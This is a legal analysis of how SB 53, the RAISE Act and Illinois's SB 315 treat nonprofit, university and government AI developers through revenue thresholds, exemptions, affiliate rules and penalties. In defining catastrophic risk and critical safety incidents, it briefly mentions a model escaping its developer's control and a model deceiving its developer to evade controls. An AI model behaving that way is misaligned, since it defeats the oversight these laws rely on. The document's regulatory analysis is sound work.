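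By September the revenue threshold had risen fivefold, to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September, listed the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the September version also divided developers into two groups, and those that passed only the compute threshold now had to produce a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The September bill was therefore stricter than the earlier version for a nonprofit with a very large model and little revenue, despite the higher revenue threshold.

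Legislators seem to have given such a nonprofit little thought. The committee's July and September synopses do not mention nonprofit developers, and when the committee proposed the revenue test, it named only smaller startups as beneficiaries. The July bill mentions nonprofits as owners of cloud computing facilities, which the state was to survey while planning a public computing cluster. It mentions academics as people to consult and as members of the consortium planning the cluster.

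The July bill would have had the attorney general define large developers by regulation from 2027, aiming at those that were "well-resourced" and at the frontier. If the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a proposal, but it could not extend the definition to them itself. An institute with a large endowment and no sales is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so the definition might have covered it even though a revenue test would not. The September amendments replaced the attorney general's power to regulate with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

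### New York adopts the California figure

The argument over RAISE also centred on small companies. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the bill could put "smaller companies" at risk. Andrew Gounardes, its Senate sponsor, replied that this "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. The $100 million cost threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not one that had raised enough from investors to train a frontier model.

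Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and opponents campaigned against it in the meantime. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a 2025 report for The Verge, Hayden Field describes an advertising campaign by the AI Alliance that began on 23 November under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Citing Meta's advertising library, Field puts the campaign's cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and its possible reach at more than two million people. It was a small part of the opposition, which the San Francisco Public Press describes as a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign across both states, funded by California technology interests.

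The AI Alliance claimed on its campaign page that the bill bound developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model, which left out the $100 million total. It also claimed that foreign developers were out of scope, although the bill applied to any frontier model deployed in New York, wherever its developer was. It made a better point about universities, that the exemption "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose".

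That criticism came from a group with many university members. Field lists New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame, along with the engineering schools of Penn and Yale. The Verge asked these institutions whether they knew they had become part of a campaign against the bill. Only Northeastern responded, and it had not commented by publication. There is evidence that the universities belonged to the Alliance, but none that they approved its advertisements. Field also describes several universities' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those ties explain little about this campaign because the article doesn't list either company as an Alliance member.

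In December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had reviewed the changes, that Hochul had crossed out the original text and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she then negotiated a compromise with Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, and signed the June bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the June text and adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It dropped distilled models and kept a university exemption, but reworded it.

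MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, concludes that the old and new versions both cover the most advanced developers. That is fair for the leading companies, but a nonprofit could be in a very different position.

### An institute with $120 million of donated money

Suppose an American nonprofit institute receives $120 million in donations and spends it all on one training run. At Olmo 3's rates, the money would buy about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, too few for any version of these laws to cover the institute. If newer chips had cut the price to $1 per 10^18 operations, the run would use 1.2 × 10^26, and the institute's position would be as follows.

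| Version | The institute's position |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (2024) | Covered, with full duties |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Large developer, with full duties |
| SB 53, as the committee proposed in July 2025 | Not a large developer, unless donations count as revenue and more than $100 million arrived in one year |
| SB 53, September 2025, and RAISE as amended | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |

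How the July version applies to this institute depends on whether donations count as revenue. American nonprofits report them as revenue on their tax returns, but a legislator worried about start-ups was presumably thinking of sales. With a $500 million threshold, the question makes no difference to the institute, which could receive and spend $120 million every year for a decade, $1.2 billion in all, without becoming a large frontier developer. Under the June RAISE bill, it would have become a large developer with its first model.

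The change has the opposite effect on a rich university. The June RAISE bill would have exempted a private university with Harvard's income that trained the same model as academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption, as MultiState notes, so in California the university would be a large frontier developer.

The $500 million threshold would at first treat a start-up that spent $120 million of its investors' money the same as the institute, because both would have less than $500 million in revenue. If the start-up's model succeeds, its sales may push it over the threshold, and the full set of duties would then apply. The institute gives its model away, so its revenue need not rise however many people use it.

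## California's SB 53

SB 53 gives developers of very large models one of two sets of duties, depending on their revenue. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), adds a chapter on frontier AI to the state's Business and Professions Code and a chapter on whistleblowers to its Labor Code. Neither chapter mentions nonprofits or exempts academic research, so the act's general definitions determine how it treats noncommercial developers.

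The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

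A developer can be covered without selling anything. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so publishing open weights counts as deployment. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A university could therefore give an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing a transparency report, but would have to publish one when it put the weights online.

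### The duties of each tier

The table lists the duties of a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less and those of a large frontier developer. Several of the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates California's response to disasters.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
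| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | Yes | Yes |
| Alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
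| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers and violations without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days | No | Yes |
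| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report has seven items, none of which concerns catastrophic risk: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put this information in a model card, the descriptive page that usually accompanies a published model, so an institute such as Ai2 would have little to add to what it already writes. The statute requires risk assessments only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them among the contents of every developer's report.

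A smaller frontier developer has no duty to assess catastrophic risk. The rule against misleading statements applies only if the developer makes a statement, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. An institute could release a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons, write nothing on the subject, and still comply with the act.

Incident reporting could require more of such an institute, although open release weakens this duty too. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. An institute that publishes weights under an open licence has authorised nearly everyone to copy and modify them, so this kind of incident could hardly occur after release. The other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that causes death or injury,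 and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A company that hosts its model may find misuse in its own logs, whereas an institute that only releases weights might learn of an incident from the news. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports.

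The act does not make clear whether an institute must report an incident involving a copy of its model that someone else has modified. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised this problem in a letter asking that the bill exclude models substantially modified by unaffiliated parties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter in its September analysis. The enacted text has no such exclusion, and the reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, a phrase broad enough to include a close derivative.

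Large frontier developers must also write a framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a capability is dangerous, how they reduce the risk, when they use outside assessors, and how they protect unreleased weights. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A university that fell into this tier could write a modest framework, but would have to follow it.

### Who can be fined

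Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only. They can incur it by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have several of the same duties, but the section sets no penalty for violating them. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the civil penalty.

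The committee's analysis gives no reason for this arrangement, though it does explain that the two tiers are meant to put stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping a baseline for all. Legislators may have thought a fine unsuitable for small developers. The trade associations had complained that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and the sum could be serious for a nonprofit, since it is more than a third of the estimated cost of training Ai2's Olmo 3 32B. However, a lower maximum fine would have addressed that concern while keeping a sanction.

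Whistleblowers have the clearest remedy against a smaller developer. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code applies to every frontier developer and protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the organisation. If the employer retaliates, they can sue, seek an injunction quickly and recover legal fees if they win. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by the more demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

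This protection covers more models than the publishing duties do. The Labor Code chapter defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, not only those above 10^26 operations. Once an institute becomes a frontier developer, its safety staff are therefore also protected when they report catastrophic risks from its smaller models.

But noncommercial projects may have few people who qualify. The committee notes that legislators removed contractors from the definition, which excludes hired red-teamers and auditors. EleutherAI began with volunteers, and much university research depends on students and visitors who may not be employees. An institute with no safety staff might have nobody who could use section 1107.1. A successful suit would protect the employee but would not make the institute publish its missing report. An employee could report the violation to the attorney general,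 but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under SB 53.

The state's unfair competition law might fill that gap. It allows lawsuits over any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and prosecutors and consumers often use it to enforce duties in other laws. The attorney general or certain local prosecutors could argue that an institute acted unlawfully by releasing a frontier model without a report, and could ask a court to order the institute to publish one. Private plaintiffs would have more difficulty because they must have lost money or property, and people who download a free model have usually paid nothing.

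The California Supreme Court's decision in *Wells v. One2One Learning* (2006) supports part of this argument. Pupils and parents had sued the operators of three publicly funded but independently run charter schools for failing to provide the computers and teaching they had promised. The court held that the operators, some of them nonprofit corporations, were "persons" under the unfair competition law. Nonprofit status alone would therefore not protect Ai2 or EleutherAI from claims under that law. The court did not decide whether the schools' conduct was unfair competition, and it noted that they competed with ordinary public schools for pupils and funding. An institute could reply that giving a model away for research is not a business practice.

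A court would also have to decide whether SB 53 allows such a suit. Section 5 of the act preserves remedies under existing law, and the unfair competition law's remedies are cumulative unless another provision expressly makes them exclusive. But the Legislature created a penalty only for large developers, and a judge might think that using the unfair competition law to fine an institute would defeat that choice. An order to publish a one-page report would be easier to defend, since it would only make the institute do what SB 53 already requires.

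### What counts as "gross revenues"

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act does not define the phrase, but "gross" implies a total before expenses, and the act does not limit that total to revenue from AI or from California. On an ordinary reading, tuition and payments for hospital treatment count in full.

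It is less certain whether donations and grants count as revenue. Nonprofits report them as revenue, which favours including them. The act's stated purpose also favours including them. In its instructions for the yearly review of definitions, the California Legislature describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced", and an institute with $600 million in gifts is well-resourced by any ordinary standard.

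Gifts could be excluded on the ground that revenue, in its usual commercial sense, is what an organisation earns from its activities. The committee at one point describes the lower tier as developers that "make less than $500 million", and an institute does not obviously "make" the money it receives as a donation. Some research grants resemble gifts, while others pay for particular work. Counting both gifts and grants seems the better reading, because "gross revenues" is broad and the act has no exception for contributions, though a court could decide otherwise.

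Whether government appropriations count as revenue could matter for a publicly funded university such as ETH Zurich. If California law applied to it, the university would be far above the threshold with its appropriation included, but might fall below it if only earned income counted.

The timing of income also affects whether a developer counts as large. American universities usually end their fiscal year in June, so one near the threshold would have to recalculate its revenue by calendar year. A nonprofit might record a large multi-year grant all at once or spread it over several years, depending on the grant's conditions. If gifts count as revenue, a single gift of $600 million would make an institute a large frontier developer for the following year, after which it could lose that status. It would still be a frontier developer, because that definition covers anyone who "has trained" a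 frontier model, with no time limit.

### Whether the University of California is a "person"

A frontier developer must be a "person", another word that the frontier AI chapter does not define. Private universities and nonprofit institutes fairly clearly count as persons, since California statutes routinely treat corporations as persons. It is less clear whether the University of California does, because it is a public body.

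Definitions elsewhere in California law do not resolve the question. In the *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, the unfair competition chapter has its own list of persons. Section 16702 has another, covering corporations, firms, partnerships and associations, but it applies only to its own chapter. The Legislature has also dealt with public bodies expressly when it wanted to. *Health and Safety Code section 117745* includes the Regents of the University of California, the board that governs the university, among the persons it covers. *CA Educ Code Section 92405* expressly excludes the state and public corporations. SB 53 does not expressly include or exclude public bodies.

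Courts therefore have to infer what legislators intended. In *Wells*, the court described a traditional rule that general words in a statute do not cover government agencies. But it recognised that "persons" does include public bodies if covering them would not interfere with their sovereign powers and there are no signs that legislators intended otherwise. The court still held that public school districts were not persons under the California False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The act's definition listed only terms usually associated with private bodies, and legislators had deleted government bodies from an earlier draft. The act also imposed triple damages, which could have diverted money from the free schools that the state has a constitutional duty to provide.

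Several of those reasons are missing from SB 53. Its chapter has no list of private bodies, and a duty to publish documents would hardly stop the university from teaching or treating patients. A $1 million penalty would also be small beside the university's revenue. But SB 53 names the university in a separate section about CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that the state is to try to house there. It also refers to governmental entities as stakeholders in the review of definitions. In *Wells*, the court counted the naming of government bodies in one part of a statute against including them in another. The parallel is weaker for SB 53 because the CalCompute section concerns a different subject, so the argument that the university is covered seems somewhat stronger, though far from certain.

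The committee's September analysis lists the university among the bill's supporters. That support is weak evidence of whether the university expected to owe any duties, because CalCompute gave it an obvious reason to support the bill either way.

The whistleblower chapter adds a complication because it is in the Labor Code, where courts have been more reluctant to include public employers. In *Stone v. Alameda Health System*, Corrigan (2024), writing for a unanimous court, rejected two public hospital workers' claim over meal and rest breaks. Her opinion relied partly on section 18 of the Labor Code, which defines a person by listing individuals and typically private entities. Bloomberg Government's *California Public Agencies Have More Wage Law Clarity Post-Stone* (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that Labor Code provisions bind public agencies only when the text expressly includes them.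 That goes a little further than the opinion, which treated such rules as aids to determining the Legislature's intent and examined each provision separately.

Section 1107.1 does not name public employers. It takes its definition of "frontier developer" from the Business and Professions Code, so a court could decide that the university is covered by that code and that section 1107.1 therefore protects its staff. The court could instead follow *Stone* and require clearer language before applying the section to a public employer. In that case, the university would have to file the reports, but its safety researchers would lack the new whistleblower protection. They could still use the older section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects employees who report violations of law.

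### Affiliates and shared projects

An affiliate is a person that controls a developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue test adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a company cannot avoid the higher tier by placing its model development in a subsidiary with no sales. Affiliates' revenue can also put a nonprofit in the higher tier.

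The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's for-profit business since the company's restructuring in October 2025 through its power to appoint and remove directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time of the restructuring. If the foundation trained a frontier model itself, it would be a large frontier developer even with a small staff and no sales, because the revenue of the company it controls would count. Its charitable purpose and minority stake would not matter, since the test concerns control. The act does not define control, but power over the board is a standard way of exercising it.

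Giving money to a developer does not by itself make a donor an affiliate. Nvidia has helped to fund Ai2, but Nvidia's revenue would count towards Ai2's only if one controlled the other or somebody controlled both. If a philanthropist appointed most of an institute's board and also controlled a company with $600 million in sales, the company and the institute would be under common control, and the institute would count as large even if its own budget were tiny.

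The same reasoning could apply to TII. Abu Dhabi's government controls the institute and also owns companies such as the oil producer ADNOC, whose revenue is many times $500 million. If those companies are under common control with TII, their revenue counts towards its total. The definition requires an affiliate to be a person but does not clearly require whoever controls both to be one, so the revenue might count even if a foreign government is not a "person". TII would then be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model with more than 10^26 operations, however little it earned from Falcon.

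The act has no rule for joint projects, so it is unclear how the threshold applies to partners that are not under common control. If two independent universities split a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally, each could say that it had used only 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A court might well treat them as having trained the model together, especially if they had formed an association for the purpose. This matters more for universities, which often share machines and staff, than for companies that train models alone. Providing the computers does not by itself make their owner a frontier developer, because the definition covers whoever trains the model.

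### Fine-tuning another developer's model

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". An institute therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its work into stages. If it uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 1.5 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold and makes the improved model a frontier model.

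The clause is less clear when two developers train the same model in turn. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a university laboratory fine-tunes it with 10^23, one three-thousandth as many. The reference to "the original training run" suggests that the company's training counts, which would make the resulting model a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the count as cumulative, but does not address whether it includes operations performed by another developer.

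The definition of a frontier developer provides the better answer, because it requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold of more than 10^26 operations. The laboratory in this example has itself used only 10^23. It would therefore have modified a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, and SB 53 would give it no duties.

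A broader reading is also possible, because that definition refers back to the count that includes the original run. Anyone who trains a frontier model a little further would then be counted as having used the original developer's computing operations too. A graduate student with a rented chip could have to publish a transparency report, and a single fine-tuning experiment could require a rich university to publish a full framework. Those consequences fit badly with the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a court would probably prefer the narrower reading.

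Under the narrower reading, the company might have no new obligations for the laboratory's version, and the laboratory would have none either, even if its changes had removed safeguards. The trade associations wrote in their letter that downstream developers routinely adapt models in ways that could increase risk, and asked for clearer treatment of them and of open-source models. SB 1047 set a separate compute and cost threshold for fine-tuning, but SB 53 does not. SB 53 also has no special rule for distillation, so if a new model were trained on a frontier model's outputs, presumably only the operations of its own training would count toward the compute threshold.

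### Three developers, one model

Suppose three American developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publish the weights. The first is a private university with $9 billion in annual revenue, mostly from tuition and hospitals. The second is a nonprofit institute funded by $150 million a year in grants. The third is a start-up that has raised $2 billion by issuing shares and has no sales. No larger organisation controls any of them, and each spends $120 million on its training run, at the lower computing price used in the earlier example.

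| | University | Institute | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the test | About $9 billion | At most $150 million | None, apart from any interest |
| Tier | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Basic report and incident reports | Required | Required | Required |
| Framework and risk summaries | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty under section 22757.15 | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |
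| Cost of the run compared with annual revenue, grants or equity | 1.3% | 80% | 6% |

The unsettled meaning of "gross revenues" changes none of these results. The university would remain above $500 million unless more than 94% of its income fell outside the definition. The institute would be below the threshold even if every grant counted. The $2 billion that investors paid for shares in the start-up is capital, not revenue, and would earn only about $80 million a year at 4% interest even if the start-up spent none of it.

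The three models could be equally dangerous, so the difference in duties reflects a judgement about what each developer can afford. That judgement seems reasonable for the institute, which would spend most of a year's grants on one training run and might have little left for a compliance team. It is much harder to defend for the start-up, which has over 13 times the institute's annual income in the bank and may exist only to build AI. The university has the most money, though much of it is tied to other purposes.

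The trade associations, citing Bommasani and colleagues, similarly argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. The associations' members include large companies that would benefit if smaller competitors had the same duties, but the criticism applies to this example regardless of their motives.

The university could also reduce its duties by giving the money to an independent institute whose board it did not control and letting the institute train the model. The university's revenue would then no longer count, and the institute would owe only the basic duties, even though the same researchers might do much of the same work. The affiliate rule would probably defeat this arrangement if the university kept the power to appoint most of the institute's board.

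### The Legislature's findings

Two of SB 53's opening findings concern developers that voluntary commitments or the act's own thresholds might miss. In finding (l), the California Legislature states that major AI developers have already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public. It concludes that mandatory, standardised reporting by frontier developers is necessary.

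The duties match this finding only in part. The framework requirement applies to large frontier developers, and the best-known of them had already promised frameworks at Seoul or published them on their own initiative. In its letter supporting the bill, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic described the requirements as formalising what it and many other frontier companies already did. For those companies, SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, with a penalty for breaking it. An institute that had signed no pledge could train a frontier model and still not need a framework, unless it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue.

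In finding (n), the Legislature acknowledges that models from "smaller companies", or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The finding does not mention nonprofits or universities, but a noncommercial model could still fit the description, because "behind the frontier" refers to the model and not to the kind of organisation that trained it.

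## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois both use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and both impose heavier duties on developers above the revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Governor Hochul signed New York's final text on 27 March 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's on 6 July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois does not require frameworks until 2028.

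Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, if it has a frontier model there. Companies can safely assume this, but noncommercial developers have to look more closely at each law. New York and Illinois both exclude government bodies, New York also exempts some universities, and Illinois requires a yearly audit that a rich private university would have to pay for.

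### New York's exemption for universities

Under New York's General Business Law, the RAISE Act does not apply to "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models" (New York State Senate, *Section 1426 Exceptions*, 2026). A second clause exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that New York universities share. Where the exemption applies, a university has no duties under the act, so it need not publish a transparency report, register with the state, report an incident or comply with the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

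The word "accredited" limits the exemption to institutions that award degrees. The Flatiron Institute in Manhattan employs scientists to do computational research, as Columbia University does, but it would not be exempt because it is part of a private charity, the Simons Foundation, and is not a college. A separate nonprofit that a university created to run a large training project would probably not be exempt either, since the university's accreditation would not automatically extend to it.

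The final text of the RAISE Act added the words "in New York state" to the exemption for accredited colleges and universities, which the June 2025 bill had applied regardless of location. Cornell could therefore train a frontier model for research without taking on any of the act's duties, while Stanford or MIT could be subject to all of them for the same research. Ai2 and EleutherAI don't qualify because they are neither accredited colleges or universities nor located in New York.

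The geographic phrase in the exemption describes the university, not the place where it does the research. Researchers at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus could therefore arguably claim the exemption, while those at MBZUAI, in the same city, could not. A university based in another state with a branch campus in Manhattan is a harder case, because the act does not specify how much of a presence in New York is enough.

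Readers of short summaries can easily miss this limit. Latham & Watkins's chart comparing the three state laws omits the exemption altogether. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* includes the limit, referring to "accredited New York colleges and universities".

An out-of-state university could challenge the limit in court. The US Constitution restricts states' power to favour their own residents in interstate commerce, and nonprofits can rely on that rule. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on a Maine tax exemption because it favoured charities that served mainly Maine residents. New York could reply that publishing a free model for research is not commerce. Even a successful challenge might not help the university much, because a court could remedy the discrimination by ending the exemption for everyone.

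As in the June bill, the phrase "to the extent" leaves a university's commercial work outside the exemption. If Columbia trained a frontier model for research and later sold access to it, the act would apply from then on, because Columbia would still be a person that "has trained" a frontier model. Columbia would have had no duties under the act before the sale, but it would then have all of them because its revenue is far above $500 million.

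The last few words of the exemption leave a smaller doubt about whether it covers a chemistry department that trains a very large model to search for new drugs. That is academic research, but arguably it is research regarding drugs, with the model as a tool. A court would probably still apply the exemption, because building such a model usually involves research into the model as well.

### Whether publishing weights is academic research

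The act does not define academic research, an omission that matters most when a university openly releases a frontier model. Publication is an ordinary part of research because other scientists need access to a model to repeat experiments on it, which is one reason projects such as Olmo and Pythia publish their weights. If publication ended the exemption, a university would have to keep its model private to remain exempt, which would hinder the academic work the exemption is meant to protect.

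But the act's definition of deployment supports the opposite reading. As in SB 53, publishing weights counts as deployment, while giving access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not (New York State Senate, 2026). Legislators therefore distinguished general use from at least some kinds of research access. A university that publishes weights does more than report its findings, because it lets anyone use the model for purposes other than research, such as answering customers' complaints.

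The terms of release would probably decide many cases. A university that published weights alongside a paper, under a research-only licence, would have a strong claim to the exemption. Its claim would be weaker if it advertised the model to businesses and ran a public chat service. Most open releases by noncommercial developers fall between these cases: the licence allows any use, but the developer doesn't sell the model. Such a release should probably still count as academic research if research was its main purpose, because the exemption concerns the university's own activity rather than later use by others. Under that reading, though, New York law would let a university put a frontier model into general use without publishing anything about its risks.

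The exemption would relieve a private university of fewer duties than it seems to, because California and Illinois have no equivalent and a publicly released model can be downloaded in both states. A New York university that publicly released a frontier model would probably still need a framework under California's law and, from 2028, under Illinois's. New York's exemption would mainly spare it that state's registration, fees and incident reports.

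### Empire AI

Empire AI provides computing power for research. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports about $340 million in public funding and $160 million in private investment for it. At Olmo 3's rates, the combined sum would pay for two or three times 10^26 operations, although it also has to cover equipment, staff and many unrelated projects. Empire AI's exemption has no "to the extent" condition, so it covers all of the consortium's work, including commercial work.

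The exemption may still help few developers. As under SB 53, the frontier developer is whoever trains the model, and supplying the computers does not by itself count as training. Flatiron's researchers can use Empire AI's machines because the Simons Foundation is a founding member, but section 1426 exempts the consortium and does not mention its members. If those researchers trained a frontier model there, they could claim the exemption only by arguing that the consortium itself had trained it.

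### Government bodies

SB 53 leaves open whether a public university is a "person", but New York's act suggests that it is not. Section 1420 lists individuals, partnerships, companies, corporations, associations and similar bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that the bodies listed before it are also nongovernmental. Since only a person can be a frontier developer, the act apparently excludes government bodies.

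State universities gain most from this. The State University of New York (SUNY) and the University of California are both legally corporations, so a lawyer could argue that the list covers them, but the stronger argument is that they fall outside it because they are government bodies. In that case they would not need the academic exemption and could sell access to a frontier model in New York without any duties under the act. Stanford, a private university, would have all of the act's duties even if it gave the same model away.

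Foreign public institutions such as ETH Zurich and TII probably benefit in the same way. A company that a foreign state runs for profit is harder to classify because it has a corporate form but a government owner.

The end of the definition could cover joint projects, for which SB 53 has no rule. If two private universities split a training run, New York could treat them as a group of persons acting in concert and count their operations together. It is less clear whose revenue would count, since neither controls the other. Two public universities could not form such a group, because neither counts as a person under the definition.

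### Models that arrive by download

Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This barely limits the act's reach over developers that publish weights. A public download page makes the model available to New Yorkers, which is deployment. The model is also operating in the state once anyone there runs a copy, since the section does not require the developer to be the operator. Even development could take place partly in New York if one contributor to a volunteer project worked there.

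A company that serves a model from its own computers could stay out of New York by refusing customers there. An institute that publishes weights could block downloads from New York addresses or forbid use there in its licence, but neither would reliably keep the model out of the state, because anyone elsewhere could pass a copy to someone there.

National Law Review notes that the location of a developer's headquarters does not determine whether the act covers it. But a New York court may lack jurisdiction to enforce the act against an institute that has no office, staff or assets in the state and has only put a file online.

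### Registration and shared costs

A nonprofit such as Ai2 would be an ordinary frontier developer in New York, as in California, but would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which could happen through a credible news story.

New York also imposes a duty on large frontier developers that California does not. Under section 1428, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of administering the act. The statement lists their names, addresses, owners and three contact people. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. A private university would find most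 of this easy. The ownership questions concern stakes in companies, and a nonprofit university has no shareholders to list.

The charge for administration is less predictable because developers must pay it "in pro rata shares", and the act does not specify the basis for those shares. Suppose administration costs $10 million a year, and the registered developers are nine companies with average revenue of $200 billion and one university with revenue of $9 billion. The university would pay $1 million if the shares were equal, or about $50,000 if they were based on total revenue. If they were based on revenue from AI, a university that gave its model away might pay nothing.

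### Whom New York can penalise

As in California, only large frontier developers face the main civil penalties. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's act lacks the whistleblower protection in SB 53, so a frontier developer's safety staff would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

The attorney general might use a more general law against a smaller developer, as in California. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek court orders against anyone who repeatedly or persistently acts illegally while carrying on a business. A court would again have to decide whether giving models away is a business.

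A separate penalty for failing to register applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. The penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". Read literally, the provision could cover a nonprofit of any size with a big enough model, or a hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

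That reading is probably wrong, because the penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. Legislators most likely meant a frontier model belonging to such a developer. The Illinois law has the same undefined phrase in its own registration section.

### What New York has done so far

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly supervises banks and insurers, administers the act through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, the office's first full-time hire, as deputy director for the RAISE Act.

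New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Under DFS guidance, the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

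Press accounts name OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that must register, but no university or nonprofit. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. DFS does not appear to have adopted any regulations under the act by early December, so it is still unclear what "academic research" means and on what basis the costs will be divided.

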